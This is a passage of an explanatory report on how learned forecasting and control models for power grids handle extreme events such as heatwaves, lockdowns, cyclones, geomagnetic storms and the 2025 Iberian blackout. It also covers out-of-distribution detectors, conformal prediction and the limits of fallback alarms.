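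They also found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather, which had less. Most of the difference between the models came from calibration. An operator could therefore make better use of Aurora's forecasts by treating any within, say, a degree of the record as a warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports an even stronger result: after statistical recalibration, AI models were more informative than physics-based ones in most settings, including at record thresholds.

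### Forecasts that give a range

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible outcomes, instead of averaging them into one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models, WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

The AI ensembles outperformed the physics ensemble at every lead time. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast about the right number of records, whereas a model with capped forecasts would predict too few. At the same lead time, 48 percent more records occurred than the physics ensemble had forecast.

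Twelve hours ahead, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a lower temperature for London on 19 July 2022 than the city reached. But the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial chance of a temperature close to the actual one.

A simple statistical correction, fitted on two earlier years, reduced the share of records that the physics ensemble missed to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Grid companies that buy a corrected forecast already get part of this benefit.

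The result also depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. The ranking was mixed when they used ERA5 instead. The AI ensembles did better again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble. The station figures are probably more relevant to a town's demand, which depends on the temperature in its streets. They compare each station with the average over a grid cell about 25 km wide, which partly explains why so many records were hotter than every member.

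Wessel and colleagues show that AI ensembles can be the better choice on record hot days, but they don't claim to have solved extrapolation. They tested one variable in one year, and many of their local records would be ordinary temperatures elsewhere. Their result is compatible with the failure in the cyclone experiment.

Wind is a harder case. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast cyclone positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, even after its developers fine-tuned it on better data than ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. A company with transmission towers in a storm's path needs accurate forecasts of both position and peak wind.

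More suitable training data may fix this. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for cyclones from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

### When people change their habits

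Electricity demand can differ from the training data even when the weather is normal. When France locked down in March 2020, offices closed and weekday demand began to resemble a Saturday's. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how this affected a model of the kind used by EDF, the country's main electricity provider. The model adds up separate learned effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand.

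| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model, told the date of the break | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The figures are average percentage errors. The original model's error more than tripled, and its forecasts were too high. An error of 5 percent is expensive, but reserves can still cover it. The model used the previous day's demand as an input, which probably kept the error from growing further.

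The adaptive version used a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive. It multiplies each learned effect by a factor, then adjusts the factors after every observation. In simplified form, with a single factor θ:

θ_new = θ_old + K × (actual demand − forecast)

The gain K determines how strongly the filter reacts to forecast errors, and it is larger when the filter treats its current factors as uncertain. If the town's model forecasts 80 MW and demand has dropped to 70, a gain that removes a tenth of the error each day gives forecasts of 79 and then 78.1. A gain that removes half gives 75 and then 72.5. But on ordinary days, such a high gain would make the forecasts follow random fluctuations in demand.

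Obst and colleagues got around this by giving the filter the date the lockdown began. The filter then treated its factors as very uncertain on that date and adjusted quickly. A person had to supply the date, which was easy because the president had announced the lockdown on television, but would be harder for a change that nobody had noticed.

The method also adapts slowly. The researchers used a separate model for each half-hour of the day, so each model got only one new observation per day. That is enough for a two-month lockdown, but a three-day ice storm would give each model only three corrections, the last of them when the storm was over.

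Data from elsewhere helped here too. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues measured how the Italian model's coefficients had changed and applied the same changes, scaled, to the French model. This reduced the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. The correction became less accurate later, when demand recovered faster in Italy than in France.

The Saturday model was poor by itself but improved the combined forecast, because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. All these tests used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, so they leave out the errors in weather forecasts that a real control room would have had. Researchers also tried new inputs, such as the data on people's movements that *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) used to correct lockdown forecasts.

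### Winter Storm Fern

During severe winter storms, errors in the weather forecast coincide with changes in how people use electricity. In December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, demand in the territory of PJM, the largest US grid operator, was several gigawatts above the day-ahead forecast while many power plants were failing in the cold. In January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, PJM's demand forecasts were too high.

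On 22 January, PJM expected demand to peak at about 147 gigawatts (GW) on the morning of the 27th, which would have been a winter record. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, found that hourly demand stayed below 140 GW throughout the storm. The forecast was therefore at least 7 GW, or 5 percent, too high.

PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes much of the error to the temperature forecast. The wind-adjusted temperature on the 27th was 6 °F higher than PJM had expected. Closures of schools and government offices also reduced demand. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., a few hours before the morning peak. No model can use those announcements in the day-ahead forecast, though an operator on the night shift could use them.

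The error had practical consequences because PJM had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on 23 January for all of 24 to 27 January. It kept more generation ready than it turned out to need. In Texas, too, demand was lower than first forecast, and ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives increased cloud cover as one reason.

Fern provides little evidence about whether demand models can extrapolate, because demand never reached the record that PJM had forecast. It shows that a forecast can fail in a storm for reasons unrelated to the limits of its training data. A monitor that checks only for unusual inputs would have flagged the predicted cold but missed that the prediction was wrong.

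### From the Sun to a tripped relay

Geomagnetic storms are rarer than cold snaps, and they can affect a grid on a mild day with ordinary demand.

1. The Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If it is heading for Earth, it usually arrives in one to three days.
2. If the cloud's magnetic field points south, it connects with the Earth's field and feeds energy into it. Strong electric currents then flow high in the atmosphere, and the magnetic field at the ground changes.
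3. A changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground, usually of a few volts per kilometre at most. It tends to be strongest over rock that conducts electricity poorly.
4. A long power line, connected to the ground through the transformers at both ends, offers the current an easier path.
5. The current magnetises each transformer's iron core in one direction. For part of every cycle the core saturates, which means that it can't hold more magnetism.
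6. A saturated transformer overheats, distorts the current, and draws much more reactive power, the part of the power that sustains magnetic fields and that the grid needs to hold up its voltage.
7. Voltage falls, and relays may disconnect equipment in response to the low voltage or the distortion.

The size of the current in the fourth step is

I = EL / R

where E is the electric field along the line, L its length and R the resistance of the whole circuit. With 2 volts per kilometre, a 200 km line and 4 ohms, the current is 100 amps. It changes so slowly that the transformer experiences it almost as direct current. A large transformer normally needs only a few amps to magnetise its core.

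This happened in Quebec in the early hours of 13 March 1989. The province lies on rock that conducts poorly, and its hydroelectric plants are at the end of very long lines. The saturated transformers distorted the current, and within about a minute relays disconnected seven compensators, the devices supporting the voltage on those lines. The lines from the James Bay power stations then tripped, and the whole grid collapsed. The sequence took about 90 seconds and left six million people without power, most of them for around nine hours.

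The relays that disconnected the compensators were simple devices with fixed settings. They worked as specified, but in conditions their engineers had not allowed for. Hydro-Québec later changed the settings and installed equipment on its long lines to block slowly varying currents.

A learned controller not trained on these currents would respond to the falling voltage with whatever had worked on normal days, and ninety seconds would leave little time to discover that this wasn't working.

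### Few storms to learn from

Solar activity follows a cycle of about 11 years, and even an active cycle may produce only one or two extreme storms. The largest storm on record was in 1859, before there were power grids or spacecraft to provide data. Even when thousands of instruments record the same superstorm, their data amount to only one example for training a forecast model.

*Cosmic-Ray-Constrained LSTM Model for Geomagnetic Storm Prediction* (2025) reports forecasts two hours ahead for 346 storms, of which 253 were weak, 80 moderate, 12 intense and one a superstorm. The model identified nine of the 12 intense storms and the superstorm. One superstorm is weak evidence that the model can predict others, because a model that detects only one in five would still have a one-in-five chance of identifying it.

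Some models do become less accurate in the most extreme events. *Discovering Governing Equations of Geomagnetic Storm Dynamics with Symbolic Regression* (2025) used an algorithm to derive equations for storm strength from past data. All the equations it tested did well on a 2015 storm, but only two beat the older models on the extreme storm of October 2003. The paper suggests this is because extreme storms were rarer in the training data.

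Two studies tested learned models on the geomagnetic storm of 10 and 11 May 2024, the strongest in about two decades. *Artificial Intelligence Could Have Predicted All Space Weather Events* (2025) reconstructed what such models would have forecast. It reports that forecasts of SYM-H, an index of how much the storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator, were accurate except late in the recovery. *Extreme Solar Storm Reveals Causal Interactions in Space Weather* (2025) tested SolarAurora, a model trained on data up to March 2024. At three hours ahead, SolarAurora forecast the May storm better than two other AI models did. Both studies were done after the storm, when researchers already knew which event they had to explain.

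They also forecast mostly global indices, which tell a grid operator that a storm is severe but not which transformers will carry the current. That depends on how fast the magnetic field changes locally. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) compared local measurements with three physics models, using the prediction efficiency

PE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the measurements)

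A perfect score is 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Most of the scores were negative. At one of the better sites, the three models scored 0.37, −0.51 and −2.42. One model's predicted magnetic field varied about half as much as the real one at most sites, while another's varied two or three times as much.

Physics-based models are therefore a less dependable fallback for geomagnetic storms than for weather. Some learned models make local forecasts, such as GeoDGP, which is cited in *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) and gives probabilities for magnetic disturbances an hour ahead. But neither physics-based nor learned models yet have a reliable record of predicting the currents that damage transformers in extreme storms.

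### What operators do with a warning

Operators can take useful precautions without an exact forecast. Reliability rules in North America require written procedures for geomagnetic storms, and the steps in them depend on how much warning forecasters can give.

| Notice | What forecasters know | Typical steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One to three days | An eruption is heading for Earth, but not which way its magnetic field points | Postpone maintenance, return lines to service, check monitoring equipment |
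| 15 to 60 minutes | Spacecraft have measured the cloud's speed and magnetic field | Reduce long-distance transfers, start plants near the cities, add reactive reserves |
| During the storm | Currents and temperatures at monitored transformers | Lower the load on a hot transformer or disconnect it, and cut off customers as a last resort |

The warning time in the second row is short because the spacecraft are only about 1.5 million km from Earth, towards the Sun. A cloud moving at 750 km a second covers that distance in 33 minutes. Many of the worst storms come from faster clouds, which leave even less time.

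Most of the early steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, so operators can tolerate a forecast with many false alarms. Disconnecting a transformer is riskier because it pushes more power onto the remaining ones and could break the N-1 rule. Storms can also disturb the satellite timing that telecom networks use, so operators may lose some measurements just as they become important.

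A storm warning could also move a four-mode controller to wider margins before its own measurements look unusual. The town would then import less power when the spacecraft measurements arrive, and so depend less on lines that might trip.

### A test with the hottest days left out

The forecasts appear to fail in different ways. A soft cap fits the results of the cyclone experiment and may also fit the single-value forecasts of temperature records. During the lockdown, errors in demand forecasts grew to a few times their usual size, then shrank as the models adapted. Clearly implausible forecasts are rare in these studies. The clearest examples are the cyclone forecasts that became unstable, which a basic plausibility check could catch. A capped forecast is harder to catch because a Category 3 storm or a 96 MW evening is plausible.

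A grid company could repeat the cyclone experiment on its own demand model to find out which failure to expect. For the town, it would remove every day above 33 °C from the ten summers of data, retrain the model, and forecast the days between 33 and 36 °C. It would also forecast those days with a second model, trained on the same number of days chosen at random, because even a good forecast tends to be too low on the days that turn out most extreme. If the first model's error grows much faster with temperature than the second's, the first model has a cap. The company should also count how often actual demand fell inside each model's stated range.

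Each FourCastNet training run took a week on four processors. A town's demand model usually trains in minutes, so training time is no reason to skip the test. The company could then add data from hotter cities and see whether the cap rises.

Passing would justify some trust at 37 or 38 °C, but less at 41 °C, where demand may already have levelled off. Researchers can also generate artificial events more extreme than any in the data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model turned it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful for exercises and for training, but as tests they are only as realistic as the model that produced them. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, lists simulated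 extremes among the possible remedies for the cap.

There is too little data on geomagnetic storms to remove any from the training set. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model catches at least nine in ten extreme storms would require it to catch 29 out of 29. If one such storm occurs each decade, collecting 29 would take 290 years.

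## Whether a model can tell that it is out of its depth

A capped forecast would do less harm if software could recognise when not to trust it. To detect this, engineers mostly measure how far the inputs lie from the training data, measure how much several models disagree, or use conformal prediction, which puts a range around each forecast based on the model's past errors.

### Distance from the training data

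A distance detector compares today's readings with those in the training data. It can use the distance to the nearest few training examples, or estimate how densely the training data fill the area around the new point. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, which allows for readings that normally move together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of new readings, μ is the list of average readings in the training data, and Σ describes how much the readings in that data vary, separately and together.

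Suppose summer afternoons in the example town average 26 °C and 75 MW of demand, with standard deviations of 4 °C and 10 MW and a correlation of 0.9. An afternoon of 34 °C and 95 MW is two standard deviations above average in both temperature and demand, and has a distance of about 2. An afternoon of 34 °C and 55 MW has a distance of about 9, although 55 MW is no further from the average than 95 MW. A frozen meter might produce such a reading. A record day of 41 °C and 105 MW has a distance of only about 4, because heat and demand have risen together as usual.

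When a model has hundreds of inputs, engineers often measure distance between features instead, the intermediate quantities a neural network calculates on the way to its output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a network learns only the features that help with its training task. The paper describes an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. The distance score ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only about 54 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent, because the training task did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs. A battery controller trained on the connected grid could have the same problem, since its training did not require it to detect the small differences in frequency that distinguish an island from the main grid.

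### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, like the five demand models whose forecasts for a 41 °C day ran from 88 to 112 MW. If the models disagree, most of them must be wrong, but they may all be wrong even when they agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that measuring disagreement doesn't compare new inputs with the training inputs, so engineers have to test whether the models diverge on unfamiliar ones. Five models built from gradient-boosted trees would probably all forecast no more than about the town's record demand, and their agreement would make that forecast look reliable.

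Tests of ensembles have given mixed results. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied ensembles of models that predict the physical effects of actions, such as how a block will move. After ten steps, unfamiliar actions made the models' error 2.6 times as large but their disagreement only 1.2 times as large. After 50 steps, the models disagreed less about unfamiliar actions than about familiar ones.

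Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) reported more positive results in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared 12 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty on seven engineering datasets, including one that tested predictions for a power plant on days hotter than any in the training data. Ensembles' uncertainty scores ranked their errors correctly but understated how large the errors were. An operator could use these scores to choose which forecasts to check first, but not to decide how much reserve to hold.

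More data can even make the problem worse. Li and colleagues show that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates and then becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Ten more mild summers of data could make the town's five models agree more closely in their predictions for the 41 °C day, even though none of that data would cover such heat.

### Ranges based on past errors

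Conformal prediction works with any forecasting model. Suppose the town keeps 99 days out of the training data and wants a range that contains the actual demand 90 percent of the time.

1. It forecasts each of the 99 days and records the size of the error.
2. It sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 MW.
3. It adds and subtracts 4 MW from the next forecast, so 90 MW becomes 86 to 94 MW.

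If the next day is the same kind of day as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the days would not change the odds, and a record heatwave does not meet it.

Golkar, de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, show that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can be badly wrong in a real hurricane season. They predicted the severity of power outages in US counties, with ranges meant to contain the actual severity 90 percent of the time. They calibrated the ranges on 2023, when no major hurricane struck the US mainland, and tested them on 2024, when three did. The ranges contained the actual severity 86 percent of the time overall, which a utility might find acceptable,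 but only 47.6 percent of the time for tropical cyclones.

Calibrating each type of hazard separately raised that figure to 79 percent and widened the ranges by 11 percent on average. But Golkar and colleagues took the hazard type from reports compiled after each event, so a utility would have to infer it from the forecast instead.

Another fix is to widen the forecast range each time the actual value falls outside it. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites work on European electricity prices in which this kind of adjustment raised coverage, the share of actual prices that fell within the range, from about 74 percent to the intended 80. The method suits gradual change, but in the first hour of a storm it has few misses to adjust to.

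A weighted version of conformal prediction gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new conditions. If there are too few such cases, it gives no finite range, which engineers could use as an alarm. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, the 11 methods that always gave a finite range covered between 40 and 75 percent of the actual values on average, against a target of 95 percent. The weighted method stayed near the target on most of the points where it gave a finite range, but it gave none for 85 percent of all points. That is reasonable in unprecedented conditions, though it leaves the operator without a forecast. The method also needs a sample of the new inputs to calculate its weights, and it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, as when the town becomes an island.

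### Why no detector catches everything

No detector design could close all these gaps, short of one that rejects everything. Suppose a detector accepts 95 percent of ordinary hours, to limit false alarms. Any event whose readings fall within the region it accepts will pass as normal, however carefully engineers drew the boundary. The town's island is such an event, because its demand is ordinary and its weather is mild. A rule that receives only demand and weather readings can't tell it from a connected town.

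Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove formal versions of this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available, whichever kind of abnormal data turns up. No algorithm can do this in general if normal and abnormal data can overlap. Detection can be impossible even without overlap, because normal data doesn't show where abnormal data will appear. Detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different detectors for different situations.

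Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnable, which roughly lets the amount of data needed depend on the situation rather than requiring one amount that suffices for all. This result is less reassuring for a grid company, which can't know whether it has enough data for an event it hasn't imagined.

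More information, such as a signal that the town's lines are open, can help where a better algorithm can't. Engineers can also compare an action's predicted effect with its actual one. On the island, the frequency would react far more strongly than the controller expected. In one test in *Nothing to Disagree About*, a surprise score flagged 85 percent of the runs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, while disagreement flagged 6 percent. These checks work only after something has happened, but frequency responds within seconds.

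### Unfamiliar and dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect safety monitor. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a detector by using correct labels for which images were unfamiliar, and tested it with two types of neural network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained only new kinds of object, which the network could not classify correctly. In most of those tests, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images showed familiar objects with altered brightness, blur or resolution, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many errors it catches.

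The COVID-19 pandemic provided a similar test for logistics software. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight models that predict details of orders, such as payment terms and shipping conditions. Each model gave a set of likely answers meant to include the right one 90 percent of the time. Between the first months of the pandemic and the period after July 2020, the share of sets that included the right answer fell from 91 to 14 percent for payment terms, but stayed at 99.9 percent for the sales office. Three standard detectors reported a shift in all eight tasks, and their readings had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy (0.19 at most). In the worst tasks, the sets got smaller as they became less accurate, so a monitor that tracked their size would have shown the models growing more certain.

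A model's dependence on its most important input predicted the damage better, with a correlation of 0.83. Two of the worst models relied heavily on document numbers, and almost all the document numbers in the later data were new. A company can check this dependence before it puts a model into service, but Lee found that the check worked much less well for neural networks than for gradient-boosted trees.

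### Critics that disagree about the consequences

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, built a detector that measures uncertainty about the results of an action. The detector is part of a reinforcement-learning controller for a local distribution network. One neural network in the controller, the actor, chooses the actions. Others, called critics, estimate the return, which is the total future reward minus penalties for overloads and bad voltages.

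Zhang's critics predict a distribution of returns rather than the single number most critics predict, so they can represent an action that usually works but occasionally goes badly. Several critics learn separately, with a term in the training that pushes their estimates apart. Each critic also runs several times with random parts switched off. In one of the two test networks, five critics with four runs each gave 20 predicted distributions for every action.

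The average variance within these distributions measures ordinary randomness. The epistemic score measures how far apart the distributions are:

EU = (1/B) Σ_b ∫₀¹ [Q_b(τ) − Q̄(τ)]² dτ

B is the number of distributions. Under distribution b, the return has probability τ of falling below Q_b(τ). Q̄(τ) is the average of Q_b(τ) over all B distributions.

A simplified example has two critics, each predicting only three points on its distribution of returns: a bad, a middling and a good outcome. On an ordinary evening, one critic predicts −30, −20 and −10, and the other predicts −34, −24 and −14. Each is 2 away from their average at every point, so the score, which is the mean squared distance, is 4. During a storm, the first critic's prediction stays the same and the second's changes to −90, −60 and −30. The distances from the average are then 30, 20 and 10, and the score is the mean of 900,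 400 and 100, or about 467. An odd input would still get a low score if the critics agreed about it.

During training, the controller gets a bonus for trying actions with high scores, so that it learns about them. In service, a high score triggers the fallback, much as in a Simplex design. Zhang sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect grid states that played no part in training, here from artificial load surges, solar dropouts, price spikes and similar events.
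2. Compare the controller's results with those of a reference controller, and keep the critical states, in which it did much worse.
3. Calculate the epistemic score for each critical state.
4. Choose a tolerated share of misses, ε, and set the threshold so that this share of critical states scores below it.

With 200 critical states and ε at 10 percent, 180 of the states would trigger the fallback, an optimisation program that calculates the cheapest settings for the current period within the network's modelled limits. Each newly trained controller needs its own threshold because raw scores are not comparable between controllers.

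The threshold has the same weakness as conformal prediction. It catches 90 percent of critical states only if future ones resemble those in the calibration set, and critical states during a geomagnetic storm would not.

### Lost reward

Zhang's main test used a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points, in which the controller set 286 values at once. The day-long abnormal episodes included false sensor readings, sudden changes in demand and real consumption data from London households. Zhang compared the critics' disagreement with four ordinary novelty detectors, which used features from the actor.

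The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal episode scores higher than a random normal one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The last two columns give rank correlations between each score and the damage, where 1 means the score ranks the episodes exactly in order of damage and 0 means no relation.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra limit violations |
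| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critics' disagreement | 0.971 to 0.986 | 5.8 to 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The ranges in the first row are for ensembles of 5 to 11 critics. The five detectors perform about equally well by the usual measure, AUROC, but only the critics' disagreement was higher on days when the controller did badly. The other four scores had a weak negative correlation with lost reward, and their correlations with limit violations varied so much between trained controllers that they may well be zero. A utility that chose a detector by AUROC alone could end up with one that reliably detects unusual days but can't identify which of them the controller handles badly.

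Even with a correlation of 0.61, many days with high penalties get middling scores, so the threshold has to be low to prevent most of the penalties. With ε at 10 percent, the fallback took over in 75.8 percent of held-out episodes and removed 94.0 percent of the critical constraint-cost gap, the extra penalty for breaking grid limits compared with the reference controller. With ε at 20 percent, it took over in 61.5 percent and removed 88.0 percent.

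If the fallback closes the gap whenever it takes over, switching to it in a random 75.8 percent of episodes would close about 75.8 percent of the gap. The score therefore improved on chance by 18 percentage points at the first setting and 26 at the second. That is useful, but if the controller is switched off three-quarters of the time, the fallback is running the system for most of it. The controller would presumably be switched off less often in an ordinary year, which has fewer abnormal days than such a test. All the results are from simulation.

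### Nine hours a year

In service, extreme conditions are rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose nine of the 8,760 hours in a year are extreme. A detector with Zhang's best figures, 95 percent detection and 5.8 percent false alarms, would produce:

true alarms = 0.95 × 9 ≈ 9

false alarms = 0.058 × 8,751 ≈ 508

Fewer than one alarm in 60 would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

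The total comes to 1.4 alarms a day. The attention budget in the French grid operator's competition would just about have allowed that many, but a human operator would probably stop reading the alarms if only one in 60 were real.

This is only an illustration, because Zhang scored whole days, not single hours. If the nine hours fell on three days, the same rates applied to days would give about three true alarms and 21 false ones. Those odds are much better, but an operator can't tell from a day-long alarm when to act.

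### Living with false alarms

One remedy is a persistence rule, which requires several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring alarms in two consecutive hours would reduce them from 508 a year to about 29. But the causes of false alarms tend to last, as when a public holiday changes demand for a whole day. If a false alarm in one hour is followed by another 80 percent of the time, the rule still leaves about 406. Waiting for a second alarm may also take too long, since Quebec's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds in 1989. More frequent readings shorten the wait, but consecutive readings are then more alike, so a second alarm adds less evidence.

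Outside warnings help more because they change the odds of an extreme event before the detector runs. Suppose weather and space-weather services issue warnings that cover 200 hours a year, including eight of the nine extreme ones. In those hours, the detector would give about 8 true alarms and 11 false ones. Because the warnings miss the ninth extreme hour, the town should keep the detector running all year, with a higher threshold outside the warning periods. The warnings only need to identify the risky hours. Their damage estimates may be far less reliable, as the 2024 hurricane season showed.

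The town can also choose a cheap first response. In the four-mode design, widening the safety margins cost €900 an hour. Doing so for all of the roughly 516 alarm hours would cost about €465,000 a year, so the wider margins would have to prevent about €54,000 of damage in each extreme hour detected. In the earlier storm, they reduced the emergency cut from 88 MW to 70 MW. Over a one-hour outage, that 18 MW reduction would justify the cost if each lost megawatt-hour did at least €3,000 of damage. If the detector runs only during warnings, the cost falls to about €17,000 a year and the break-even point to roughly €2,200 per extreme hour.

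The same detector could not justify waking an operator or disconnecting a transformer 500 times a year. For those steps, the town should also require direct evidence of trouble, such as an open breaker or an action that does not have its usual effect.

### Evidence from working grids

Zhang's central result, that the critics' disagreement tracks the damage, needs a test on a real grid. Several utilities could run a detector based on this disagreement for a few years without letting it control any equipment. Every few minutes, it would record a score and the action the learned controller would have taken. Engineers would work out the best action in hindsight and estimate how much worse the controller's choice would have been. They could then count how many of the worst hours the detector flagged in time to act and how many false alarms it gave in a year, and measure how closely its scores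 tracked the losses.

The utilities would have to set their thresholds before a storm, because a threshold chosen afterwards will always seem to have worked. They should also count each storm as one test, however many extreme hours it brings, so a single utility might wait decades for an answer. Pooling results would shorten the wait, but less than in proportion to the number of utilities, because neighbouring grids often face the same storm.

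## Whether people can take over in time

Even if a detector flags the right hours, an operator who is handed control still has to work out what is wrong, choose an action and carry it out before the grid collapses. Investigators of past blackouts have shown fairly precisely how much time operators had. How much time people need is less clear and probably depends on what they were doing before the alarm.

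### Eighty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a well-documented example of a fast collapse. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. The slides for its release, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describe the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage.

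Voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment supplies it. A lightly loaded line supplies more than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, operators switched these reactors by hand.

At 12:03, power began to surge back and forth across the peninsula about 0.6 times a second. A slower oscillation, between distant parts of the European grid, followed at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France used measures they had prepared for this, connecting more lines and reducing exports, and each oscillation ended within about five minutes. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the same measures pushed the voltage up. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the oscillations had pulled the voltage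 down. Each step made sense at the time, but together they left the grid with less protection against high voltage.

At 12:22 the operators began to reconnect reactors. They also decided to start more conventional power plants, which can regulate voltage. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the plant it chose needed 90 minutes to start. To have it running by 12:32, the operators would have had to call it by 11:02, an hour before the first large oscillation.

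At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the voltage began to climb quickly. Large renewable plants were reducing their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it. Then a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing a good deal of reactive power. Losing that absorption raised the voltage further, and more plants disconnected.

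| Time | What happened | Time available | What people could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two oscillations | 19 minutes | Carry out prepared measures, which they did |
| 12:22 to 12:32 | Voltage rises but stays within limits | 10 minutes | Reconnect some reactors; too late to start a plant |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage climbs faster | 57 seconds | Too little time to switch the remaining reactors by hand |
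| 12:32:57 to 12:33:16 | The Granada transformer trips | 19 seconds | Perhaps notice the trip |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:24 | Another 1,655 MW trips within two seconds, then the grid collapses | 8 seconds | Nothing |

The fast phase lasted 84 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for low frequency. Speed alone was not enough, because cutting off customers raised the voltage further, as Red Eléctrica notes.

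The usual thresholds would not have helped either. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage only after 30 seconds, and the earlier oscillations met none of its criteria. Engineers use that scale after the event, but an alarm with the same voltage threshold would not have sounded before the grid collapsed.

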